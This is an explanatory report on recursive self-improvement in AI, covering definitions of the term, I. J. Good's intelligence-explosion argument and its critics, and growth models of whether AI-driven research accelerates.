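# Recursive self-improvement: the case for an intelligence explosion and the case for gains limited to some domains

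## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then help to build the systems after them. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The term "recursive self-improvement" came later, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, with making it popular in the 2000s. For a long time, mostly philosophers and forecasters used the term. By 2026, AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were using it about their own work, because their staff now use each model to do part of the work of building the next.

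The "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is slightly misleading. Early writers pictured a single program that reads and rewrites its own code. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects many definitions, including Yudkowsky's 2007 description of a "seed AI" as an AI designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Today, a company runs many copies of a finished model, and those copies do some of the work on a different, later model. This process also depends on the laboratory's staff and chips.

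### Building a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. It is a neural network, which uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Developers set the weights by training the model, not by writing them by hand.

In pretraining, the network goes through an enormous body of text and predicts, piece by piece, what comes next. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the same predictions would have been a little more accurate. Developers track the average error, called the "loss". The resulting model has learned a great deal but mostly just continues whatever text it receives, and post-training makes it useful to people. In part of post-training, the model learns to imitate good sample answers. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task,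 a scorer grades the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scorer can be a person, another model, or an automatic check, such as a unit test for code or a proof checker for mathematics. Researchers call the signal from an automatic check a verifiable reward, and it requires so few resources that a training run can use it millions of times.

Before a final training run, teams test changes to the data mix or the network's design on small models and keep what works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You, of the research group Epoch AI, that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs and the other 90% went into experiments. Josh You counts as experiments all training that did not directly shape the weights of a public product.

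AI systems can now help at most of these points, though very unevenly. Models write training data for other models. *Lecture 7* of Lambert's course on post-training says this became workable only with models of roughly GPT-4's level, because earlier ones were too unreliable. Models also help with code. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, it said that its team had used early versions to debug the model's own training. Futurism's *Creation Myth* is somewhat sceptical of the grander readings of that claim.

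Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, divide AI development into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them, picking the next idea). They report that Anthropic's model, Claude, already matches or beats skilled people at carrying out an experiment someone else has specified, but lags well behind them at choosing goals in both engineering and research. These findings come from Anthropic's internal data about its own product. The division is similar at OpenAI, where people still set the priorities and judge the results, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

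### Compute, efficiency and capability

Compute, or computing power, comes in three kinds. Training compute goes into making the model that a company releases. Experimental compute is for testing research ideas, and inference compute is for running finished models, whether they are answering customers or doing research. A laboratory that wants more AI systems doing research needs more inference compute to run them, as well as experimental compute to test their ideas. Little is known about how laboratories split their research spending between inference and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues looked for public figures on the inference share and found none.

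More chips are not the only route to a better model. Researchers also find ways to get the same result from less calculation, and algorithmic efficiency, written *A*, measures how far they have come:

*A* = 1 / (training compute needed to reach a given capability)

If a result that once took 100 units of compute now takes 50, *A* has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to train a model to the pretraining loss of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about nine and a half doublings in seven years, or one every nine months. The estimate covers one small, old model and one kind of error, and they note that a fuller account would look at what models can do and whether an improvement works equally well at every scale. Still, *A* is the most relevant quantity for self-improvement, because an AI researcher can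 improve algorithms even if nobody buys more chips.

Capability itself is harder to pin down. Two measures recur in the debate.

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, publishes a measure called the time horizon. It gives models a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Anthropic gives about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. The model itself may work much faster than a person, and one with a 12-hour horizon might finish a 12-hour task in twenty minutes. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* therefore misdescribes the horizon as how long a model can keep going before it fails. A 12-hour horizon also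 doesn't mean that the model can replace a person for 12 hours of any kind of work. The measure is nearing its upper limit, since METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours.

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number per model, so that models can be compared even if they were not run on the same tests. A score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues take a slope from Epoch's data that implies doubling training compute is associated with a gain of about 4.5 points. Because the index pools so many tests, a rise in it does not show which abilities improved, which matters when judging how far the gains spread.

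### One phrase, several meanings

Every use of the term "recursive self-improvement" involves some feedback from what models can do to how good the next models are, but people disagree about how much feedback the term requires. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham sorted the uses of the term in a note for METR and found people talking past each other.

In its loosest sense, the term covers any feedback. Whitfill and Cunningham attribute this use to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Elon Musk and the discussion forum LessWrong, among others. The programmer Willison (2026) describes it as "when AI systems help train their successors". By this definition, recursive self-improvement is plainly under way. The drawback is that almost any technology qualifies, including lathes, which machinists have long used to make parts for better lathes.

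In a stricter sense, the term means feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, so that each doubling takes less time than the last instead of the same time. METR's example of this usage is Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects. In his Interconnects post *Lossy self-improvement*, he requires that the loop be closed, that each round yield a bigger improvement than the one before, and that friction not erode the gains. He uses this definition to argue that current systems will fall short. He expects "lossy" self-improvement instead, with models at the centre of the development process and progress that looks more like a straight line in retrospect.

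Favaro and Clark care about autonomy instead. They keep the term for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and say that no such system exists yet. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, is close to this in its April 2025 version, which equates recursive self-improvement with "fully automated AI R&D". But the test attached to those words is odd. A model passes if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that this took in 2024, and keeps that up for several months. The speed criterion does not mention who does the work. A building full of people with very good tools could meet it. (OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).)

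Speed and autonomy can increase independently, so these uses don't fit neatly into a single sequence like Turing Post's, in which a model contributes to AI development, then its contribution makes the next round more effective, then the process continues without people. Progress could slow down even after AI took over every research job, if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the AI researchers' abilities. A laboratory could also keep accelerating for years with people choosing the direction throughout.

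Even a single speaker may use the term in more than one sense. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 460*, separates a "maximalist" version, which is autonomous, from a "prosaic" version, in which the laboratories' productivity compounds. He thinks the prosaic version has begun at Anthropic. OpenAI now talks of progress towards recursive self-improvement in the loose sense and uses "full RSI" for something it does not yet know how to achieve safely. GPT-5.3-Codex, which helped to debug its own training, counts as a case of recursive self-improvement under Willison's wording but not under Favaro and Clark's. On Lambert's criteria, nobody could tell without seeing whether the improvements in later models were larger.

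Academic terms are no clearer. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and complain that labels such as "self-refine" and "self-play" cover quite different goals. A chatbot that revises its own answer improves that answer but does not make its successor any better.

In this report, "recursive self-improvement" loosely means that AI systems help make more capable AI systems, which then help make still more capable ones. The term implies neither full automation nor acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues use a separate term, *self-sustaining acceleration*, for the stronger claim about speed, to avoid confusing the two. "Intelligence explosion" here means a very rapid rise in AI capability driven by this loop. Some authors, including Cunningham and colleagues, reserve that phrase for the much stronger claim that capability goes to infinity in finite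 time.

### Two questions and three pictures

AI progress could be speeding up simply because companies keep hiring researchers and buying chips. The loop sustains its own acceleration only if progress would keep getting faster with the same number of people and the same training compute every year. That acceleration might be temporary, because AI might speed up the parts of model-building it is good at until the remaining parts limit overall progress, a pattern that Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

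How far the gains spread is a separate question, because the loop only requires AI to be good at AI research, not at other work such as nursing or settling a boundary dispute. Cunningham and colleagues model this by splitting capability into a narrow kind that improves algorithms and a broad kind that raises output in the wider economy. Only the narrow kind feeds back into the loop. They admit that this division is too simple. The real boundary may depend on how easily someone can check a result, in which case mathematics and most programming would improve quickly along with AI research. Narrow gains could also spill over into other domains, for instance if a narrow system discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

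AlphaGo Zero, a system that DeepMind built in 2017, is an extreme case of gains that stay put. As Scientific American recounts, it learned the board game Go by playing itself millions of times, and within days it could beat the versions that had beaten the best humans. None of that skill reached beyond the board. (It was not recursive self-improvement in the sense used here, since people designed the learning method and AlphaGo Zero did not build a successor.)

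Accelerated gains can spread only if the loop accelerates, which leaves three possibilities. An ordinary town hospital can illustrate them.

If the self-improvement loop weakens, AI still helps build AI, but each improvement is harder to find than the last, and progress depends on how much money, talent and hardware people put in. A hospital's software for drafting letters, for example, gets better every year or two, much as phones did. Staff come to rely on it gradually, and no single year stands out as the turning point.

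In **narrow acceleration**, progress speeds up sharply in software, AI research and other work that is easy to check. A hospital replaces its poor booking system over a weekend for almost nothing, and fixes security holes before anyone exploits them. But a consultant treating an elderly patient with four illnesses and a worried daughter has only slightly better help than before.

**Broad acceleration** means that the speed-up reaches most other mental work and, later, physical work. In a hospital, AI systems would handle an elderly patient's case better than the consultant does, and would also run the budget and the complaints desk. Some years later, robots would turn patients and clean operating theatres. Some things would still be slow. Anthropic points out that no amount of intelligence can reveal in advance what a drug does over decades of use.

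## Good's argument for an intelligence explosion and its critics

I. J. Good made the case for an intelligence explosion in one short passage, and people have argued over it for sixty years. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. (Writers date the paper to either 1965 or 1966.) Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Step by step, the argument runs:

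1. People will build a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine can design a machine better than itself.
4. The better machine can do the same, and so can the one after it.
5. So machine intelligence will leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 2 is hard to deny. Step 3 seems to need more support, which the philosopher Chalmers (2010) provides in *The Singularity*. A better designer than any human can design something better than the best that humans could design. Humans designed the first machine, so the new design is also better than the first machine.

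The first problem with the argument is at step 4. Suppose the first machine builds a successor 10% more able than itself, the successor manages only a 5% improvement, the next one 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is better than its maker, as Good said, but none is ever more than about 21% more able than the first. If each improvement were 10% instead, 49 of them would multiply ability more than a hundredfold. So Good's argument requires each gain to make possible another of similar size, and he gives no reason in the passage to expect that.

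Good's use of "better" also suggests that ability is a single quantity, but a machine might be excellent at writing code and very bad at deciding what code to write. The only input he mentions is design, but an explosion would also require enough chips, electricity and experiments, and each generation would have to be developed quickly enough.

Chalmers divided the argument into explicit steps, so that a critic would have to say which step fails. He starts with AI at the level of an average person, moves to AI+, which is more intelligent than any human, and ends with AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each step has its own premise and a rough timetable, with AI arriving within centuries and each later step within decades of the one before. The argument holds only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of interest in building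 better machines, or deliberate prevention. Chalmers thought lack of interest and prevention were the most likely to stop an explosion.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the method to produce geniuses. Copying a brain into a computer has a similar problem, because past a certain point improving the copy makes it more faithful to the original but no more intelligent. Machine learning looks extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm and run it for longer. This premise has held up so far, as developers have spent years extending one method, the training of neural networks, and the models have kept improving. But people did most of that work, so it doesn't show how well the models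 would do it themselves.

### Does each gain pay for the next?

The step from AI+ to AI++ requires the much stronger assumption that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis.

He also gives it a formal version. Let *G* be some ability, such as programming, and let *G′* be the highest level of *G* that a system can build into another system. The thesis is that if one system has δ times as much *G* as another, it also has at least δ times as much *G′*. Now suppose people can build a machine with δ times their own *G*, where δ is more than one. That machine can then build things at least δ times better than people can, which means at least δ times better than itself. After *n* generations:

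*G* of the *n*th machine ≥ δⁿ × *G* of people

The mathematics is sound, so the conclusion depends on whether the thesis is true. Chalmers supports it mostly with one comparison. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human was relatively small, yet it enabled Turing to design a computer when an average human would have designed nothing of importance.

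In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) understandably finds the Turing example unconvincing. Turing worked at the very start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so his case can't show that returns stay high after many rounds of improvement. The example also conflates intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. It also isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything.

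Chalmers's fallback is that the thesis only has to hold for one kind of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but good ideas would still have to keep coming for a long time, through 49 rounds of 10% gains. Chalmers himself called the thesis perhaps the most promising target for opponents. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 contributions to a journal symposium on his article concentrated on it.

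Eliezer Yudkowsky treats the same problem as one of investment. A mind puts effort into improving minds, gains some ability, and uses that ability to make the next improvement. The result depends on the rate of return. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that each side write down the return curve it believed in. He wanted to rule out some of the curves by testing them against human evolution, the progress of chess programs and Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years.

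Yudkowsky also draws on the evolution of the human brain. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should stop enlarging them once the benefit of a larger brain no longer outweighs the extra energy it needs. In our ancestors, that limit kept rising over the last few million years. Yudkowsky infers that the benefit of additional brain tissue was increasing, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving too. This is decent evidence that additional thinking power can bring increasing returns. It is weaker evidence for recursive self-improvement, because brains were shaped by natural selection rather than designed by the previous generation, and natural selection did not become more effective as brains improved.

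Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* defended the hypothesis at length, put the matter as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort one more unit of intelligence costs. Once an AI does most of its own design work, optimisation power rises as the AI improves. If recalcitrance stays level, growth is exponential. If it falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than that, and in Bostrom's worked example intelligence goes to infinity after 18 months. He didn't believe in the infinity. As MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* points out, he called his equations "intended for illustration only" and treated one-dimensional intelligence as a simplification. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,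 which Yudkowsky founded under an earlier name.)

Bostrom suggests two reasons why recalcitrance might be low: an AI might have spare hardware to spread onto, or a large store of written knowledge to absorb. *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, sets out the ratio and the range of takeoff speeds Bostrom considers, from minutes to centuries, and calls the case for the faster ones weak. It says that both sources of gains seem largely used up already, and that each could provide a gain only once. Thorstad adds that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that it has brought us only limited progress.

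Bostrom also appeals to Moore's law. If computing capacity doubled every 18 months while the effort behind it stayed roughly constant, then each extra unit of capacity must have taken less effort to add. Thorstad disputes the premise that effort stayed roughly constant. He cites economists who found that sustaining the doublings between 1971 and 2014 took an eighteenfold increase in research, and he concludes that recalcitrance rose.

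The correction is right, but it doesn't by itself establish the conclusion. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies capacity by about three million. The last doubling took 18 times the effort of the first but added millions of times as many transistors, so the effort per extra transistor fell enormously. Bostrom's recalcitrance measures effort per unit of intelligence gained, so whether it rose or fell depends on whether intelligence increases with the number of transistors or with the number of doublings.

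Thorstad argues for something closer to doublings. He cites work by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, where exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. He also notes that if intelligence rose in step with transistor counts, computers would be 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972, which few people would accept. But some of these measures are weak evidence. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic by construction. An extra 400 points means ten times the odds against the same opponent, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Chalmers had already written that for any measure of intelligence on which the explosion argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails.

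Thorstad's better argument, which doesn't depend on a scale of intelligence, is that discoveries get harder to make as research goes on. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. The number of drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. An AI researcher may have a better memory and read faster, but it too would be left with the harder discoveries.

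That is a serious obstacle to Good's argument but doesn't refute it. In Thorstad's examples, the extra research effort had to come from outside, through more people and more money. In recursive self-improvement, some of it comes from the improvement itself, because a better AI, or more copies of it, does more research. So progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, if research effort grows faster than the difficulty. Economists have had much the same argument about economic growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* presents falling research productivity as strong evidence against forecasts of explosive growth, and reports Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's reply that explosive growth still happens if returns diminish slowly enough.

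Thorstad also makes his task easier by attacking a strong claim, that growth keeps accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He allows that the growing difficulty of finding new ideas may not much slow a process that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Most of his case wouldn't apply to a loop that compressed ten years of AI progress into two, which would still be a very big event.

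### Is ability one thing?

In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, objected to the idea of general intelligence. He began with the "no free lunch" theorem that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. From this he argued that intelligence is meaningful only relative to a particular kind of problem, and that human intelligence is specialized for being human, much as an octopus's is for being an octopus.

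Yudkowsky answered him almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The theorem counts every possible world equally, including worlds of pure noise, and ours isn't one of those. His example is an old rule for guessing the next flip of a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the chance of heads is:

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule's estimate of the chance of heads is about two in three. The rule starts with no assumption about which way the coin leans, but after a few hundred flips it does well whether heads come up 73% of the time or 7%. With a fair coin it gains nothing and loses very little. A person is more general still, because a person can notice that the flips keep repeating heads, tails, tails, while the rule only estimates that a third of them are heads. So in a world with patterns,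 some methods are more general than others.

This deals with the theorem, but it doesn't show that a system that gets better at one kind of work will get better at the rest. An explosion in *every* ability requires that to be true.

Chollet also argued that a mind needs the right body, upbringing and culture, so improving the brain alone can achieve only so much. If raw intelligence were enough, he said, the people with the highest IQs would already be solving all our outstanding problems. Yudkowsky replied that all humans have nearly the same brain, so we can learn little from the differences between them about what a very different mind could do, just as we couldn't learn the limits of human engineering by studying the cleverest chimpanzee. He also argued that needing some experience doesn't mean needing so much that it slows everything down. In three days, AlphaGo Zero surpassed everything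 people had learned about Go.

The chimpanzee reply is good, but the Go reply is weaker because AlphaGo Zero had exact rules, a clear result at the end of every game, and an opponent that could play as fast as the chips allowed. A system learning how patients respond to a treatment has to wait for those responses. Chollet's point about environments still applies wherever feedback from the environment is slow.

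Chalmers gives a version of the argument that doesn't assume ability is one thing. Let *G* be an ability that can be used to increase itself, and let *H* be an ability that people care about, such as doing science or making peace. If *G* explodes, *H* explodes too, provided a large enough rise in *G* reliably brings some rise in *H*. He admits that this condition may fail. For example, programming ability could explode without any increase in the ability to solve scientific or social problems.

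His reply is that *G* needn't correlate with *H* directly, as long as it correlates with the ability to *build* systems that have *H*. A brilliant programmer who is a poor diplomat may still know how to build a machine that is good at diplomacy. This is plausible for some abilities, but it assumes that the designer can tell when the machine is getting better at them.

### What the loop needs from outside

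In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "go foom". Hanson, an economist, thought of ability mainly as a huge stock of useful knowledge that many people and firms build up in small pieces and copy or buy from each other. A single project with a clever design would still lack most of that stock, so he expected the whole economy to speed up together, with no one machine leaving it behind. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into how minds work might let one system pull away from everyone else.

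Chollet's essay makes the related point that no individual could build an AI, and that civilisation as a whole will build it and keep improving it. Yudkowsky answers that people are bad at pooling their brainpower. Garry Kasparov alone won a chess match against thousands of players who coordinated through an online forum and were led by four chess masters. Talking is a slow way to connect brains, and AI systems might connect much faster.

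Hanson's objection is mainly about whether one company would pull ahead of the rest. Progress could still accelerate if many companies shared in it. Current practice looks more like the shared progress he describes, since laboratories buy their chips from other companies and copy methods from their rivals. This leaves open how fast the whole system can improve.

The overall speedup depends on the slowest part of the process. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process becomes instant and the last tenth doesn't speed up, the whole runs only ten times faster. Yudkowsky accepts something like this. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, with computers but no new physical experiments, and guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of 50 instead of 1,000. He also thinks computers a thousand times faster would speed up today's researchers by at most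 a factor of five. Neither figure comes from a measurement. Still, Yudkowsky is one of the keenest defenders of the explosion, and he finds the 50-fold speedup alarming even after taking off 95% for bottlenecks.

He adds that clever agents look for ways around bottlenecks, which is why a shortage of wheat didn't halt the world economy in 1200. That is a fair point, but the economy had centuries to find them. A laboratory producing a new generation of models every few months would have much less time to get another power station built.

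Chollet says that physics, mathematics and medicine have advanced at a roughly steady pace for decades despite ever more researchers and better tools. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent history but blames human bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect to hamper a single unified AI. He gives no evidence that bureaucracy is the cause. Thorstad's argument that ideas get harder to find once the easy ones are taken explains the same pattern at least as well, and that difficulty would affect an AI too.

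Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disputed a different part of Good's argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Good's scenario begins when an ultraintelligent machine appears in an otherwise ordinary world. Christiano thinks this won't happen, because before anyone has an AI that is superb at improving AI, somebody will have one that is quite good at it, and people will already be using it. He therefore expects the acceleration to build up over years. He defined a gradual takeoff as one where world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period. Even that would be faster than any economic growth in history, so Christiano disagrees with Good about how suddenly the acceleration would begin, but still expects it to happen.

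Defenders of a sudden takeoff usually reply by returning to the comparison with chimpanzees. A fairly small change in brains took our ancestors from simple tools to the Moon, so a small change in an AI could matter as much. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology, whereas companies work very hard to make AI useful at every stage. Experience so far supports him. Models were writing useful code and debugging training runs long before any of them could do the whole job, and METR's time horizons grew from minutes to hours over about two years rather than all at once. That doesn't rule out a sharper acceleration later, once the people doing the remaining steps are the bottleneck.

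### From coder to superintelligence

All these versions of the argument depend mainly on a premise Good left out, that each gain in intelligence makes the next one possible. Chalmers calls it proportionality, Yudkowsky calls it the return on cognitive reinvestment, and Bostrom expresses it through recalcitrance, the denominator in his equation for the rate at which intelligence improves. None of them establishes the premise, and Thorstad doesn't refute it.

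The argument for an intelligence explosion from today's systems needs another premise, that skill at coding will lead to skill at research and then at everything else. Good's argument doesn't need it because his machine surpasses everyone at all intellectual work, including designing machines, before the explosion starts. The current loop starts with systems that are strongest in software and, by Anthropic's own account, well behind skilled people at choosing what to work on.

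*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, does this with a chain of milestones. The first is an automated coder, which Kokotajlo and colleagues call a "superhuman coder". It can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company does, but faster and more cheaply. The next is an automated researcher, which matches the best human AI researchers at the whole job, including choosing experiments. The researcher then improves until it far exceeds any human at AI research, and the chain ends with a superintelligence that is much better than the best human at every mental task. To estimate the time between milestones, they considered how long human researchers would take to get from one to the next without AI, then shortened that time according to how much AI would speed up the research.

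The first link, from coder to researcher, depends on judgement about which experiments are worth running. An automated coder can run many more experiments, but if it lacks this judgement, people still have to choose among them, and a laboratory has limited compute for testing bad ideas. A model could plausibly acquire this judgement, because AI research produces many experiments with measurable results to learn from.

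The last link is harder to defend. It requires Chalmers's *H* to rise with *G*, so that an AI that is superb at AI research either becomes good at law, medicine and diplomacy or can build something that is. The designer would need to find out whether its new AI doctor was better than the old one, which would still mean waiting to see how patients recover, however fast the training was. If every link holds except this one, AI research speeds up enormously but most other work doesn't, which is narrow acceleration rather than the explosion Good had in mind.

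## When a feedback loop accelerates

Good took it for granted that each gain in machine ability would pay for another of similar size. People who model the loop mathematically put that assumption into one number, the growth exponent *p*:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*p*

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, and the left-hand side is its rate of increase. The constant *k* scales that rate, and *p* determines how the rate changes as efficiency grows.

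When *p* is exactly 1, doubling *A* doubles the speed, so efficiency grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. When *p* is below 1, doubling *A* less than doubles the speed, so the percentage gradually falls toward zero, even though AI is still helping. When *p* is above 1, the percentage keeps rising.

Doubling times show the difference best. Going from 2 to 4 means covering twice the distance from 1 to 2, at a speed 2^*p* times as high. So each doubling takes 2^(1 − *p*) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months:

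| *p* | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7% longer | 11 months | 84 months |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 3 months | 45 months |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency about a thousandfold, so a small change in *p* moves that point by years.

At *p* = 1.1 the doubling times shrink fast enough that infinitely many fit into about 90 months, so efficiency in the equation becomes infinite on that date (a singularity, or vertical asymptote). In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) is not sure that anyone working on these models expects this to happen. The usual view is that the equation stops matching reality some time before then, but may describe a very large rise in capability until it does.

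The early part of the curve is a poor guide to which regime applies. The first three doublings take about 19 months at *p* = 0.9, 18 at *p* = 1 and 17 at *p* = 1.1, and measurements of AI progress are much too rough to detect a one-month difference. The speed of progress is also a poor guide, because it also depends on *k* and on outside inputs. If *p* = 1.1 and the first doubling takes 20 years, progress accelerates, but ten doublings still take about 150 years. A laboratory that keeps buying chips and hiring people can improve very quickly even with *p* below 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models the loop with a delay, also concludes that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the loop has passed the threshold.

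### Where the exponent comes from

Most recent models get *p* from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in general:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

*L* is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ measures the gain from having more researchers at the same time. It is at most 1 because people duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate, an effect economists call stepping on toes. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers get about one and a half times as much done. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, as fish do in Thorstad's unstocked pond.

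With a fixed number of researchers, *p* is 1 − β. That is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so technology's growth rate falls toward zero. Jones's explanation was that technology had still grown exponentially because the population had too, partly thanks to the technology.

AI changes the equation because AI researchers are software. If *K* is the computing power available to run them, their number depends on how efficiently they run:

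*L* = *K* × *A*

When efficiency doubles, the same chips run twice as many researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *K*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

When compute is fixed, this is the equation at the start of the section, with *p* = 1 + λ − β.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, who together get 1.52 times as much done. But ideas have become harder to find, which multiplies the growth rate by 0.71. Multiplying the two effects gives about 1.07, so the growth rate rises by 7%, and *p* is 1.1. If λ were 0.4 instead, the doubled workforce would get only 1.32 times as much done, the growth rate would fall by 7%, and *p* would be 0.9.

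So the loop accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if the ratio λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the return to research, *r*, and it has a convenient meaning. Imagine that the number of researchers and the level of efficiency both grow at steady rates. For the growth in efficiency to stay steady, the benefit of the additional researchers must exactly cancel the growing difficulty of the work:

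λ × (doublings of *L*) = β × (doublings of *A*)

Efficiency therefore doubles *r* = λ/β times for each doubling of research effort. Researchers can estimate *r* from two historical growth rates without knowing λ or β separately, so the empirical debate is mostly about *r*.

An estimate of *r* shows whether the loop accelerates, but not how strongly. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and ten doublings take 45 months. With λ = 0.06 and β = 0.05, *r* is still 1.2, but *p* is only 1.01 and ten doublings take 58 months, barely faster than an ordinary exponential.

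Ord uses the letter *r* for the exponent *p*. It is easy to mistake this for the return to research, because both numbers cross 1 at the same point. But an *r* of 1.2 in his paper means a stronger acceleration than a return to research of 1.2 with the values of λ and β above.

Applying Jones's work to AI requires two strong assumptions. The first is that AI systems do all the research. The second is that a gain in the efficiency of training a model is an equal gain in the efficiency of running it. Training and running efficiency often improve together, because a better algorithm may reach the same ability with a smaller model, but a method that halves the compute needed for training doesn't necessarily halve the compute needed to run each AI researcher.

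### Adding up the loops

Jones's equation has a fixed form, and nobody knows whether AI research follows it. Cunningham and colleagues use a more general method that needs only elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each input to whatever it helps to produce, and give each arrow an elasticity. A loop is any route that leads from efficiency back to the speed at which efficiency improves. To find out whether the whole system accelerates:

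1. Multiply the elasticities along each loop.
2. Add up the results for all the loops.
3. Compare the total with one.

Their basic model has two loops. In one, the current level of efficiency directly makes further improvements easier or harder to find. The other loop runs through capability: better algorithms produce a more capable model, which speeds up research on algorithms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct loop has an elasticity of 0.5. Suppose also that 1% more efficiency brings 2% more capability, and that each 1% of capability makes research 0.3% faster. The total is:

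0.5 + (2 × 0.3) = 1.1

So 1% more efficiency makes efficiency rise 1.1% faster, and its percentage growth rate goes up. If the loops' total were exactly one, the growth rate would stay level, and below one it would fall. In Jones's equation the direct loop is 1 − β and the loop through AI labour is λ, so the total is *p* again.

Capability has no natural unit, but the choice of scale doesn't affect the product. On another scale, 1% more efficiency might bring 4% more capability instead of 2%. Each 1% of capability would then speed up research by only 0.15% instead of 0.3%, so the product would still be 0.6. A modeller can therefore estimate how strongly the loop feeds back without having to define intelligence.

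The method also shows that a return to research above one is enough only in a laboratory where AI systems do all the work, so that 1% more efficiency means 1% more research effort. If people still do much of the work, and 1% more efficiency adds only 0.4% to total effort, then *r* has to exceed 1/0.4, or 2.5. As AI takes over more of the research, the threshold falls towards one, so a loop can start to accelerate without ideas getting any easier to find.

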